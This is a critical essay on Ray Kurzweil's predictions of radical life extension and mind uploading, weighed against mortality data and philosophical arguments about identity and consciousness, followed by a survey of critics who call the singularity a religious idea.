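Suppose a woman can expect 40 more years at today's death rates. Each year she lives uses up one of them. If medicine adds 0.2 years to her remaining life expectancy during that year, she ends it with 39.2 years left. At that pace, her 40 years will last 50. If medicine adds half a year every year, they will last 80, and if it adds a full year, they will never run out. Survivors do slightly better than this, because anyone who gets through a year has escaped that year's deaths. These figures are averages, and Kurzweil says an accident could still kill a healthy 20-year-old tomorrow.

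In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said medicine was adding about four months to life expectancy each year and expected the gain to reach a full year between 2029 and 2035. He has since raised the estimate to five months and settled on 2032, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40 year olds live forever?*. His figures are roughly consistent, because if the gain rose from four months to five in two years and kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach twelve in about 2034. But he gave Science Friday no source for the four months, and his 2001 essay wrongly predicted that medicine would be adding more than a year every year within ten years.

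In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* (Next Big Idea Club), his summary of the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes solving ageing as reaching the point where your risk of dying no longer rises as you get older. How long people would then live depends on where the risk stops rising. If it stops at 0.1% a year, roughly the risk of a healthy adult in their thirties, they would live another 1,000 years on average. This helps explain Kurzweil's claim, reported in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive. At 1%, roughly the risk at 65, the average is another 100 years. At 10%, the risk in the late eighties, it is only ten, so very old people would need treatments that lowered their risk to live much longer.

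### What the death rates show

Olshansky and colleagues (2024) tested the prospects for much longer lives in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. S. Jay Olshansky has studied life expectancy for decades. His team used data from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, where people live longest, and added Hong Kong and the United States. They defined radical life extension as a gain of about 0.3 years of life expectancy per year, less than a third of what Kurzweil needs. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an account from a foundation that favours longer lives, gives their main results:

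- Gains in life expectancy have slowed markedly since 1990.
- At current death rates, 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men in these populations will reach 100. Hong Kong does best, with 12.8% and 4.4%.
- To raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, death rates from all causes would have to fall by 20.3%. For men, going from 82 to 83 would take a fall of 9.5%.
- A life expectancy of 110 would require a cure for most of today's major causes of death.

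Life expectancy is getting harder to raise because most deaths in rich countries now happen in old age. Saving a child may add 80 years to a life, but an 88-year-old who survives a heart attack is likely to die of something else fairly soon.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. They followed 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. By the end, the average yearly gain in life expectancy had fallen to 55 days for men and 35 for women, about half what it had been in the 1990s. But in the regions where people live longest, such as northern Italy and parts of Spain, life expectancy kept rising by about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. They conclude that human life expectancy has not reached its limit. They also note that in the 1960s many experts thought progress was over, just before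 deaths from heart disease began to fall sharply.

This is a good reply to Olshansky, but it does little to support Kurzweil, because a steady gain of two months a year never reaches the twelve he needs. The demographer James Vaupel, a well-known optimist, relied on a similar trend in his paper *In Methuselah's Mould*. Life expectancy had risen by 2.5 years per decade since 1840, and he thought it could reach 100 in six decades, "but not 500".

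| Months added per year | Where the figure comes from | How long 40 remaining years would last |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Women in Europe's leading regions, Bonnet and colleagues | 46 years |
| 2.5 | Men in the same regions, Bonnet and colleagues | 51 years |
| 3 | Long-run trend, Vaupel | 53 years |
| 5 | Kurzweil's current estimate, Business Today | 69 years |
| 11 | Just short of escape velocity | 480 years |
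| 12 | Escape velocity | No limit |

The demographers' figures are for life expectancy at birth, which also rises when fewer children and young adults die. Those gains don't help someone who is already 70, so death rates at older ages are a better test. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, or rises by about 9% with each birthday. To stop that risk from rising with age, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8% a year. In the 2010s, the chance of dying between 75 and 84 fell by 1.4% a year in the regions that Bonnet and colleagues studied. Between 55 and 74, it fell by 1.2% a year for men and 0.7% for women. Death rates at these ages would therefore have to fall at least six times as fast as they did then.

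De Grey objects to Olshansky's title. He agrees that large gains will need breakthroughs against ageing itself, but says the study gives no reason to call such breakthroughs implausible. The biologist William Mair makes a similar point in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Nobody was using a treatment designed to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so the statistics can't show whether one would work. Olshansky and colleagues themselves write that the limits "are not brick walls". These points are fair, but they only defend the possibility of a breakthrough, and Kurzweil has forecast one within six years.

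### Can AI speed medicine up enough?

Kurzweil thinks AI will bring the breakthroughs. On Science Friday he mentioned AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins, compared with the roughly 170,000 that scientists had already worked out. He also said Moderna had used AI to find its Covid vaccine in two days. But Moderna then needed eleven months to test the vaccine and get permission to use it. That was extraordinarily fast, and researchers could tell within months whether the vaccine worked because Covid symptoms appear within days of infection. A treatment that slows ageing would take much longer to test, because its effects appear over years.

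Kurzweil's answer is to replace people in the trials. In The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*, he says researchers will be using "simulated humans" by 2030. Accurate simulations would remove the main delay, but researchers would have to check their predictions about ageing against what happens to real people as they age.

The treatments are at an early stage. Life Biosciences, a Boston company, planned the first human trial of partial cellular reprogramming for 2026. The technique aims to make old cells behave like young ones, and the trial would test it on damaged nerves in the eye. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, notes that other optimists give later dates than Kurzweil. De Grey gives about even odds of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

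A qualification in the 2024 book makes the forecast hard to check. According to Hopewell, Kurzweil wrote that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach escape velocity by around 2030. National life expectancy could therefore stay flat while a few careful people believed they had reached it. In 2014 the richest 1% of Americans, who presumably had excellent doctors, had a life expectancy of 89 for women and 87 for men, which was much higher than the national average but far from an escape from death.

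### Is a person a pattern?

Even people who stopped ageing would eventually die in accidents, so Kurzweil wants to make minds independent of bodies. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he says we will copy our "mind files" to new hardware as we now copy documents to a new computer, and staying alive will depend on making frequent backups. Someone who forgot might have to go back to an older version of themselves. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he names the lack of a backup as one drawback of a biological brain.

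This assumes that a person is a pattern of information, which could exist in another material. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of his essays, argues for that view from the body's turnover. Most of our cells last only weeks, and the longer-lived ones keep replacing their molecules. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years although the water changes every millisecond. (He exaggerates slightly, since the DNA in most neurons of the cortex lasts a lifetime, but few people would say that their identity depends on those particular atoms.)

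Kurzweil then raises the copy problem. Suppose engineers scan him in his sleep and build a perfect copy. They wake him and tell him that he now exists in a more durable form, so his old body is no longer needed. He would object, because he is still there. The copy has all his memories, but from that moment it has its own experiences, and he might not even know that it exists. He concludes that the copy is someone else, and that destroying the original would be the end of him, even if nobody else noticed.

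Gradual replacement seems to avoid this, because the old and new versions never exist side by side. But Kurzweil argues that it ends in the same state as copying him and destroying the original, with a new Ray and no old one, so he must die in this case too. Yet his body already replaces its molecules gradually, so by this reasoning he is constantly dying and being replaced by someone very like him. That conclusion is absurd, but Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved.

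The weak step is the claim that two processes are equivalent if they end in the same state. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Each replacement seems to leave the same person, so the original person should still be there after a hundred months. A defender of gradual replacement can say that an unbroken history matters as well as the pattern. That would suit Kurzweil's forecast of a slow merger, in which the original person never exists alongside a duplicate.

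Kurzweil has argued that a copy of him would not be him. If he died in a crash and engineers restored him from last night's file, they would be making a copy, so by his own argument the backup would not save him. He could use the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity is not what matters in survival, and that having a future person continue your memories and character is about as good. That is a serious position, but it offers less than Kurzweil's readers may expect from the word "immortality".

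### Reading the pattern

To copy a mind, engineers would have to know which features of the brain carry it. Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, reports that neuroscientists don't know how the brain encodes thoughts and memories. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, but researchers disagree about what carries the information. It might be how often a neuron fires, the exact timing of the pulses, or large groups of neurons firing in step. The brain may use several codes at once, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan there may be no universal principle behind them.

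The neurobiologist Steven Rose objects that the brain also computes above and below the level of neurons, through hormones and genes. If he is right, a scan of the connections between neurons would miss part of the mind. Andrew Schwartz, who had taught monkeys to control robotic arms through brain implants, said that nobody had any idea how the brain stores memories. His work shows that an implant can be useful even if nobody fully understands how the brain encodes information, but moving an arm requires far less information than copying a mind.

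Engineers could build language models without understanding the brain, but they would need to understand it to copy a particular person. Kurzweil could answer that a sufficiently detailed scan would capture the brain's code even if nobody understood it, much as a photocopier can reproduce a page in any language. But someone would still have to decide how much detail is enough. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which they made by slicing and photographing the brain of a dead fly. That brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many.

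### Would the copy be conscious?

The American philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He said a computer does nothing more than this, so it doesn't understand either. Searle used the argument against Kurzweil in a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He agreed that brains are machines, but thought that a simulation of a brain would no more be conscious than a simulation of a storm would be wet. If he was right, a person who uploaded their mind to a computer would still die, because the upload would be only a very good imitation of them, without consciousness.

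Kurzweil replied that the man in the room is like a computer's processor, only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole. He said that he understands English, although none of his neurons do. Searle had already answered this kind of reply by supposing that the man memorises the rulebook. The whole system is then inside his head, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Kurzweil's comparison with neurons shows that a whole can understand when its parts do not, so Searle's story doesn't prove his conclusion. However, the comparison doesn't prove that a computer running the right program would be conscious.

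Kurzweil himself thinks no instrument could detect consciousness without philosophical assumptions built into it. He predicts that people will come to accept machines as conscious because the machines will show all the subtle signs we associate with feeling, but he calls this "a political and psychological prediction" that science could not verify.

Merging slowly with machines might not let people escape death either. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi thinks consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates its information. In an article published alongside Horgan's, he says that circuits attached to a conscious system may remain outside its consciousness. On this theory, which many neuroscientists dispute, a person might think with a million times more computing power but still be conscious only in the original brain. When that brain died, the machinery would keep running without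 consciousness.

In a chapter for the volume that Eden co-edited in 2012, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether "software immortals" are a matter of science or faith. Parts of the idea are scientific, since experiments could show whether anyone can scan a brain in enough detail and whether the resulting program behaves like the person scanned. Experiments could not show whether the program feels anything or whether the person has survived, at least if Kurzweil is right about consciousness detectors. He points out that we also merely assume other people are conscious, but they have brains like ours, which is a reason to think they have experiences like ours. We would not have that reason with an upload, and a person would have to decide whether to trust the upload before giving up their body.

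### The chatbot of Fredric Kurzweil

Kurzweil has already tried to recreate his father, Fredric, a conductor and pianist who died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. According to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023), Kurzweil began building a chatbot from his father's papers in 2016. His daughter Amy, who wrote a graphic memoir about the project, helped to transcribe them. The family digitised thousands of documents, including lecture notes, love letters and letters asking for work. The program answers typed questions with relevant lines from the archive, so every answer is something Fredric wrote.

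Kurzweil says the answers are similar to what he remembers his father would have said. The chatbot therefore shows that a good archive and a search program can give a family some sense of contact with a dead relative. It is not evidence for mind uploading, because it contains Fredric's sentences but no model of the mind that produced them. It also contains none of his music, though Amy says her grandfather was shy and fully expressed himself only in music. A newer language model could write new sentences in his style, but these would be guesses at what he might have said.

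In The Rumpus' *AI as Memoir* (2024), Amy says the chatbot is of course not really Fredric. She thinks of it as a memoir with several authors, including him, her father, herself and the Google engineers who worked on it.

Her father has a more ambitious plan. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him describing how an AI could send nanobots to collect DNA from around the grave, then send others into his own brain to read his memories of his father. It would combine these with the 50 boxes of papers and possessions he keeps at home. But the genome supplies only the brain's initial design, and whatever experience added to Fredric's brain was lost when he died. Kurzweil's memories could add only what he knew of his father by the age of 22. The result might convince everyone who remembered Fredric, because they would not know what was missing. But Kurzweil argues in his own essay that even a perfect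 copy of himself would be a different person, and by that argument an imperfect copy of Fredric would be too.

A living person could leave a much fuller record. Amy says her father believes we will eventually be able to record every aspect of experience, including smells, movements and what happens in our guts. She thinks we should admit we don't know whether such a recording would miss some part of being a person. He has told her he is building a chatbot of himself, and by early 2024 people could talk with his books. She said she had not tried it "because he's right there".

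## Why do critics call the singularity a religious idea?

Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his dead father sounds religious, and he uses religious language himself. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he calls the freeing of the mind from its biological limits a "spiritual quest". He explained why in the 2001 essay. He sees evolution as producing more and more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, all of which the monotheistic religions say God has without limit. He concludes that evolution moves towards God but never gets there, because even exponential growth stays finite.

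Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Near*, which includes a conversation in which he tells Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, that people need a new religion. He says the main role of the old religions has been to make death seem acceptable, because until now nobody could do anything else about it. The new one would keep their respect for human consciousness and add the respect for knowledge found in science and the arts. Gates suggests it needs a charismatic leader, and Kurzweil answers that leaders belong to the old model. When Gates asks whether this religion has a God, Kurzweil says it doesn't yet but will, once intelligence has spread through the universe and woken it up.

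In the same book he insists that his view rests on understanding, not faith. He also means less by "transcend" than a theologian would, because his sense of the word requires nothing supernatural. Random strokes on a canvas are only paint, he says, but the right arrangement of them is art, and in that sense the pattern transcends the material.

These statements fit together if Kurzweil thinks that he discovered some facts about technology and then noticed their religious importance. His critics suspect that the religious hope came first. But they make at least four different charges, and often run them together:

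- the idea descends historically from Christian hopes;
- it has the same structure as an apocalyptic religion;
- it gives people who have lost their faith a substitute for it;
- it works socially as a religion, with prophets, believers and authority.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. The seven-day week, for instance, has a religious origin, but taking Sunday off is not an act of worship for an atheist.

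### Descent from Christian hopes

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), published two years before Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the historian David Noble made the broadest argument that technological hopes descend from religious ones. According to Noble, Western Christians in the early Middle Ages began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost in the Fall. He traced this hope through monks, Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the engineers of his own day, and found it in nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI.

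In *God in the Machine* (2017), the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn calls transhumanist theories of the future "a secular outgrowth of Christian eschatology", the doctrine of the last things. She traces them through a line of Christian thinkers. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, tried to make an elixir that would transform the body as St Paul says the resurrection will. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian Orthodox ascetic Nikolai Fedorov argued that humans could take charge of evolution and raise the dead themselves, through knowledge and shared labour instead of a miracle. In 1949 Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, proposed that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge until they joined with God at an "Omega Point". His friend, the biologist Julian Huxley, removed the theology and in 1951 named the remaining idea transhumanism.

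The link between Teilhard and Huxley is the strongest, because the two men knew each other. The link to Kurzweil is much weaker. His six epochs resemble Teilhard's scheme, in which matter gives rise to life, life to mind, and all minds converge at the end. The philosopher John Gray noticed the likeness in a review for The New York Review of Books, but he also says that nothing in Kurzweil's work suggests he was familiar with Teilhard or the other mystical writers he resembles. Gray found a precursor closer to science in J. D. Bernal, a Marxist crystallographer. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), named after the traditional enemies of the soul, Bernal imagined brains living in cylinders, wired together to share thoughts without speaking, and a humanity that might finally turn into light.

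O'Gieblyn adds that the word "transhuman" first appeared in an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the change in Dante's body as he rises through heaven. The shared word doesn't show that anyone took the idea from Dante.

Christianity and transhumanism could also have arisen separately from the same wish. The sociologist James Hughes, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, describes transhumanism as a modern form of ancient desires found in many cultures. Before the Enlightenment, he says, people could express these desires only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices. An essay in The Kenyon Review argues instead that Kurzweil's immortality is specifically biblical because it preserves the individual's consciousness, whereas Hindus and Buddhists regard consciousness and personality as impermanent.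 That is a good reason to doubt that every religion hopes for what Kurzweil wants, but the wish also existed outside biblical religion. Taoist alchemists in China spent centuries looking for elixirs to keep particular people alive.

Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether the modern belief in progress is itself religious. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith held that it is the Christian story of salvation without God. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* that the two differ because Christian eschatology expects something outside history to end it, while the belief in progress extends a process already under way into the future. By Blumenberg's test, Kurzweil belongs with the believers in progress because he extrapolates from existing trends, although his talk of a "rupture" in history sounds more like Christian eschatology.

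In eighteenth-century Britain, though, many people held both ideas at once. Joseph Priestley, the chemist who discovered oxygen, was also a minister, and he thought the progress of knowledge was God's way of bringing the world to a glorious end. He helped found English Unitarianism, the liberal tradition in which Kurzweil learned about religion as a boy. Kurzweil is more likely to have absorbed such ideas through Unitarianism than through Teilhard, but this is only a guess.

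### Geraci's "apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the content of religious and singularity beliefs, so he mostly avoids having to trace who read whom. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) starts from Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and the Book of Revelation. According to these texts, good people suffer because evil has power over the world, but God has planned to defeat it soon and then set up a perfect kingdom. Sin has tainted human beings, so they will need glorified bodies to live there.

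Geraci finds the same pattern in popular books about AI, chiefly Moravec's and Kurzweil's. In these books, the limits of the body replace evil, evolution replaces God, and a virtual world replaces the kingdom of God. He calls the result "Apocalyptic AI". Some features of the pattern fit Kurzweil better than others.

Geraci begins with dualism, saying that these authors think of mind and body as separate and consider the body a hindrance to the mind. Kurzweil does complain about the brain's "mere hundred trillion extremely slow connections". But he calls himself a "patternist", and a pattern has to exist in something, so his minds always need matter of some kind. Ancient dualism was also about good and evil, while Kurzweil's complaint is about the brain's limited capacity and speed.

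Alienation, the sense of living in a world that has gone badly wrong, fits Kurzweil only in part. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch date from after the Romans destroyed Jerusalem and its temple. Kurzweil feels something similar about death, which he told *Rolling Stone* he had experienced "as a tragedy". He is cheerful about most other things, and a chapter of his 2024 book argues that life is getting exponentially better. Geraci's most striking quotation on this point, that the worst thing about dying is the loss of knowledge, comes from Moravec.

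Kurzweil's promise of a new world is a much closer match to apocalyptic religion. He predicts that "dumb" matter will turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" and calls this the destiny of the universe. He also expects the change to begin within most of his readers' lifetimes, just as the first Christians expected a new world in theirs. But he has warned that people may fail to meet the dangers and not survive, whereas no apocalyptic prophet would have said that God's plan might fail.

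Geraci is also right about the new bodies, or at least he was in 2010. St Paul promised believers bodies that would not decay. In 1999 Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine", and he later described software people who live on the Web and project bodies wherever they want them. His recent forecasts are more about adding machines to the brain a person already has, which moves him towards a view that Geraci attributes to the British engineer Kevin Warwick and treats as an exception to the pattern.

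The last religious parallel is the resurrection of the dead. Kurzweil says the program that re-creates his father could be "more like my father than my father would be", a stranger claim than most Christians make about resurrection. But Geraci goes too far when he says that Kurzweil, like Moravec, considers a replica as good as the original, because Kurzweil has argued that a perfect copy of him would be someone else. His method also needs boxes of papers and living people who remember the dead, so it couldn't re-create the billions who left no trace.

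Dualism and alienation make apocalyptic religion a protest against the present world, but they are the features that fit Kurzweil worst. He has more in common with Priestley, or with postmillennialism, the belief that the world will get steadily better and that Christ will return only at the end of a long golden age.

Geraci's list does not include every parallel. Kurzweil says the singularity is like the sun, hard to look at directly and better seen by squinting. Proudfoot compares this with Anselm of Canterbury, the eleventh-century theologian, who wrote that the light in which God dwells was too bright for the eye of his soul. The words are similar, but Kurzweil, unlike Anselm, also gives numerical estimates for what he describes, such as calculations per second.

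### Robots in Japan

Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes how people think about robots comes from Japan, where the religious background is different. In Shinto, the native tradition, a sacred power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and man-made things as well as in gods. When Japanese factories began installing industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 the biologist Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some visitors prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, though he has said nobody can be sure that a robot will ever be conscious.

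None of these people expected robots to end history or to carry their minds away from their bodies. Geraci could argue that if the facts about computers led everyone to the same vision, the Japanese would have arrived at it too. This is a fair point about the vision but a weaker one about the forecasts, because priests who bless a factory robot aren't predicting anything about computing in 2045, and a Japanese engineer who plotted Kurzweil's 49 machines would have got the same curve. Geraci wants people to notice the religious background because popular science books influence what governments and companies fund. He doesn't claim that this background makes the predictions false.

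### A purpose for the universe

Some critics think the law of accelerating returns itself contains a religious belief that the universe has a purpose. Gray argues that Kurzweil goes beyond science in three ways. Kurzweil treats evolution as moving towards more order, although Darwin's theory gives it no goal. He calls the increase in order progress, which is a value judgement. And he says that the purpose of human life, and of the universe, is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

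The science writer Adam Becker makes a related charge in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He points out that most of the biological milestones on Kurzweil's chart are steps on the way to human beings. A biologist interested in life as a whole would have no reason to choose them, because beetles and bacteria have been evolving for just as long as we have. Becker says Kurzweil surely knows that evolution has no goal but chose the milestones as if it had one.

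Gray and Becker are right that Kurzweil's account assumes a purpose before considering any evidence, because he defines order as "information that fits a purpose". That definition weakens any reply that he only means a trend without a purpose. It is less clear how much this damages his case, because he calculated the dates 2029 and 2045 from the price of computing and estimates of what a brain does, and he would get the same dates if the universe had no purpose.

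Without the purpose, Kurzweil would need another reason to welcome the result, and Gray asks why anyone should want it. Kurzweil answers that the essence of being human is to reach beyond our limits, but people can do that in many directions. Nietzsche thought compassion was a limit that higher men should outgrow, and Gray doesn't see how Kurzweil could object. Gray also isn't attracted by a universe that thinks as one mind. Love and courage need separate people, so he thinks both would disappear along with the differences between us.

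### A substitute for lost faith

O'Gieblyn knows from experience how the thesis can take the place of a religion. She studied at Bible school to become a missionary, then dropped out and stopped believing in God. Her teachers had divided history into stages and taught that the present was the second to last, with Christ's kingdom on earth to follow. After she left, she missed this story more than she missed God.

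In 2006 a bartender at the jazz club where she worked lent her *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It also divided history into stages and predicted another transformation soon. She carried the book everywhere in her backpack and worried that people would see her with it. Her reading led her to Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. She soon began searching the biblical prophets for signs of the computer revolution and wondering whether she could pray to whoever was running the simulation.

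O'Gieblyn thinks transhumanism is seductive because it promises to restore "the transcendent hopes that science itself has obliterated". Transhumanists don't believe in a soul, but the idea of a pattern that can outlive the body meets the same need. They disagree about whether to upload the mind or to freeze and repair the whole body, much as early Christians disagreed about whether only the soul would rise or the body too. O'Gieblyn is surprised that transhumanists argue as though nobody had discussed the question before.

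Her essay is good evidence that Kurzweil's book can fill the gap for a reader who has one, but it doesn't show how common such readers are. She trained as a missionary, which is hardly typical. The writer George Gilder suggested that Kurzweil was offering people a substitute for the traditional faith they had lost. Kurzweil quotes the remark in his 2005 book and calls it understandable, but says he wasn't looking for a new faith. He started studying trends to time his inventions.

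Kurzweil has also given a second account of his motives. According to Becker, he says that his father's death first made him think about what future technology could do. He spent some time after college working out how one might bring back the dead. Both accounts could be true, since he could have plotted the price of memory chips for business reasons and also had a personal reason to care where the trend led.

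Horgan has less patience with this longing. He debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit, which he called "a revival meeting for the faithful" in *Singularity Schtick*, an article for Scientific American. In the same article, he wondered whether Kurzweil still believed any of it or was only selling books, lectures and health supplements. More recently, he wrote in *The Singularity Cult* that Kurzweil's "yearning for immortality" would be poignant if he and his followers were not so arrogant and well connected. The two articles suggest very different motives, and Horgan offers little evidence for either.

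Horgan makes a better argument there against Kurzweil's claim that the brain must be manageable because the genome is short. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, Horgan noted, they had found more and more complexity and very few treatments. This objection doesn't depend on Kurzweil's psychology or the loss of his father.

### Prophets, believers and authority

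The charge that people use the singularity as a religion is about a movement more than one man's motives. In Becker's account, two futurists started a magazine in 1988 called *Extropy*, named as the opposite of entropy, the physical measure of disorder. Their group declared entropy "the supreme enemy of human hope". Both founders had taken new names, as monks and nuns do. Max O'Connor became Max More, and Tom Bell became Tom Morrow. The group had a statement of principles, conferences, parties and an email list, on which the young Bostrom was very active. Kurzweil later quoted More's principles in *The Singularity Is Near*, and Becker calls him the public face of the movement.

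The investor Steve Jurvetson calls Kurzweil's extension of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who doesn't admire Kurzweil's ideas, told Becker's readers that for many influential technologists they are "guiding principles, not just amusements". In a 2010 New York Times article, *The First Church of Robotics*, Lanier argued that engineers had created a new religion. He worried less about their hopes of immortality than about people deferring to software. Those who believe that machines are becoming superior minds, he thought, will let software judge their students, their credit and their taste in music, when they ought to ask who wrote it and why.

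Lanier's worry makes sense whether or not the singularity comes, so it isn't evidence for or against Kurzweil's forecasts.

Other observers have noticed something like religious practice. In *Transcend*, Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman give menus, exercises and doses of supplements, and promise that careful readers can "live long enough to live forever". The novelist Cory Doctorow, in an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, can't decide whether belief in the singularity is about technology or the spirit. He finds "all the trappings of spirituality" in it, because believers expect that those who keep themselves pure and live right will see the day when they leave their flesh behind. Geraci thinks that Kurzweil made his film of *The Singularity Is Near* to win converts. He also mentions *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil whose public tickets sold out at the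 2009 Tribeca Film Festival.

Much of this would describe any movement. Political parties also have principles, conferences and revered founders, and cookery writers also tell people how to eat. Sociologists usually look for shared rituals or binding rules as well before they call something a religion. Some transhumanists have these. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt founded Terasem, whose members hold regular gatherings and profess four "truths", one of which is that God is technological. Kurzweil has readers, business partners and a university in name only, but no congregation. Horgan's comparison is still useful as a warning against relying on authority. When a newspaper suggested that people should take the singularity seriously because so many clever people do, he replied that he knew clever Catholics and Buddhists too, and that their faith doesn't make resurrection or reincarnation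 any more credible.

### The rapture of the nerds

The best-known jibe is that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase the SF Encyclopedia traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's science fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). Later writers changed it to "the rapture of the nerds" or "of the geeks", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

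The joke refers to the rapture that Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) made famous among American evangelicals. In his account, believers vanish almost without warning before a time of disaster on earth and receive new bodies that never age, while everyone else stays behind. The expectation that nerds will leave their bodies for computers while unbelievers go on dying sounds rather similar.

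The joke comparing the singularity to the Rapture fits some versions of the singularity better than others. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people wake in the far future to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared, perhaps into a singularity. Vinge saw the resemblance, and in an afterword he called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that evidence for the singularity was appearing just as the year 2000 excited religious interest in such things. The joke fits Kurzweil's version less well, because he expects people to merge with their machines over years, as the price falls until almost everyone can afford it. In his account nobody vanishes, and people who decline to merge are looked after.

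People who use the phrase as a put-down also tend to forget that the nerds in MacLeod's story were right, since they had their rapture and were conscious afterwards.

### No God, no judgement, and dates that can fail

The comparison with Christianity fails most obviously over God, because Kurzweil's God doesn't exist yet. It didn't create the world, gives no commands and can't hear prayers, so believers have nobody to worship or obey. Gray nevertheless concludes that the singularity is, by Kurzweil's "own admission", a religious conception, and quotes his line that evolution moves inexorably towards God. Gray leaves out the end of the sentence, where Kurzweil says that evolution never quite reaches God.

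Kurzweil's future also has no last judgment. In most Christian and Jewish accounts of the last days, God separates the righteous from the wicked, and for people who have suffered injustice, this is the point. In Kurzweil's future, a murderer can have nanobots as easily as a saint, and Doctorow's joke about living right applies only to diet. O'Gieblyn, who had lost her faith over how a good God could allow so much suffering, found Kurzweil's version a relief, because if people bring about their own redemption, nobody has to explain why God took so long.

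The eternal life Kurzweil predicts is not guaranteed to last. He concedes that software "does not necessarily survive forever", since someone has to keep moving it to new machines. Gray adds that the machines would need a civilisation to maintain them and a universe that doesn't end.

Religious groups have named plenty of dates, which weakens another distinction that Kurzweil's defenders often draw, that anyone can check his dates. Lindsey suggested that everything might happen within about 40 years of the founding of Israel in 1948. O'Gieblyn grew up among pastors who kept announcing new dates for the rapture. William Miller's followers expected Christ on 22 October 1844, and when he did not appear, some of them decided that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could see it. Kurzweil similarly, though less drastically, defended a prediction by counting each core of a processor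 as a separate computer.

The main difference is that people can check much of Kurzweil's forecast before the final date. Anyone can look up how much computing $1,000 buys this year. Strangers have graded his predictions one by one, and he agreed to let a committee that includes his opponent decide a bet. He has also changed his figures, for example when he lengthened the doubling time for computing from a year to sixteen months. He is less careful in his predictions about his own body. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would return him to a biological age of forty, and Becker remarks that "this doesn't seem to have worked out". If he dies too soon, he plans for robots to scan his frozen corpse, and there is no date by which that plan could be said to have failed.

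### False salvation, or God's work

In *Technological Salvation*, the theologian Ted Peters takes up Becker's phrase "the ideology of technological salvation" and treats belief in the singularity as idolatry, which means trusting something people have made to do what only God can do. He draws on sources including the physicist Becker and Pope Leo XIV. Peters rejects the singularity as a false religion, which is almost the opposite of Horgan's objection that it is too much like a religion.

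The charge of idolatry rests on a disagreement about what is wrong with people. Kurzweil sees the trouble as slow thinking, forgetting and death, while most Christians would say it is sin. In his best-selling book *The Purpose Driven Life*, the American pastor Rick Warren wrote that God wants people to become godly, which is a change of character, and that the wish to become gods is Satan's oldest temptation. He wasn't writing about Kurzweil, but the objection applies, because a cruel man with a million times more computing power would be better at cruelty. Kurzweil includes love among the things that evolution produces more of, but he doesn't chart its growth as he does that of computing power.

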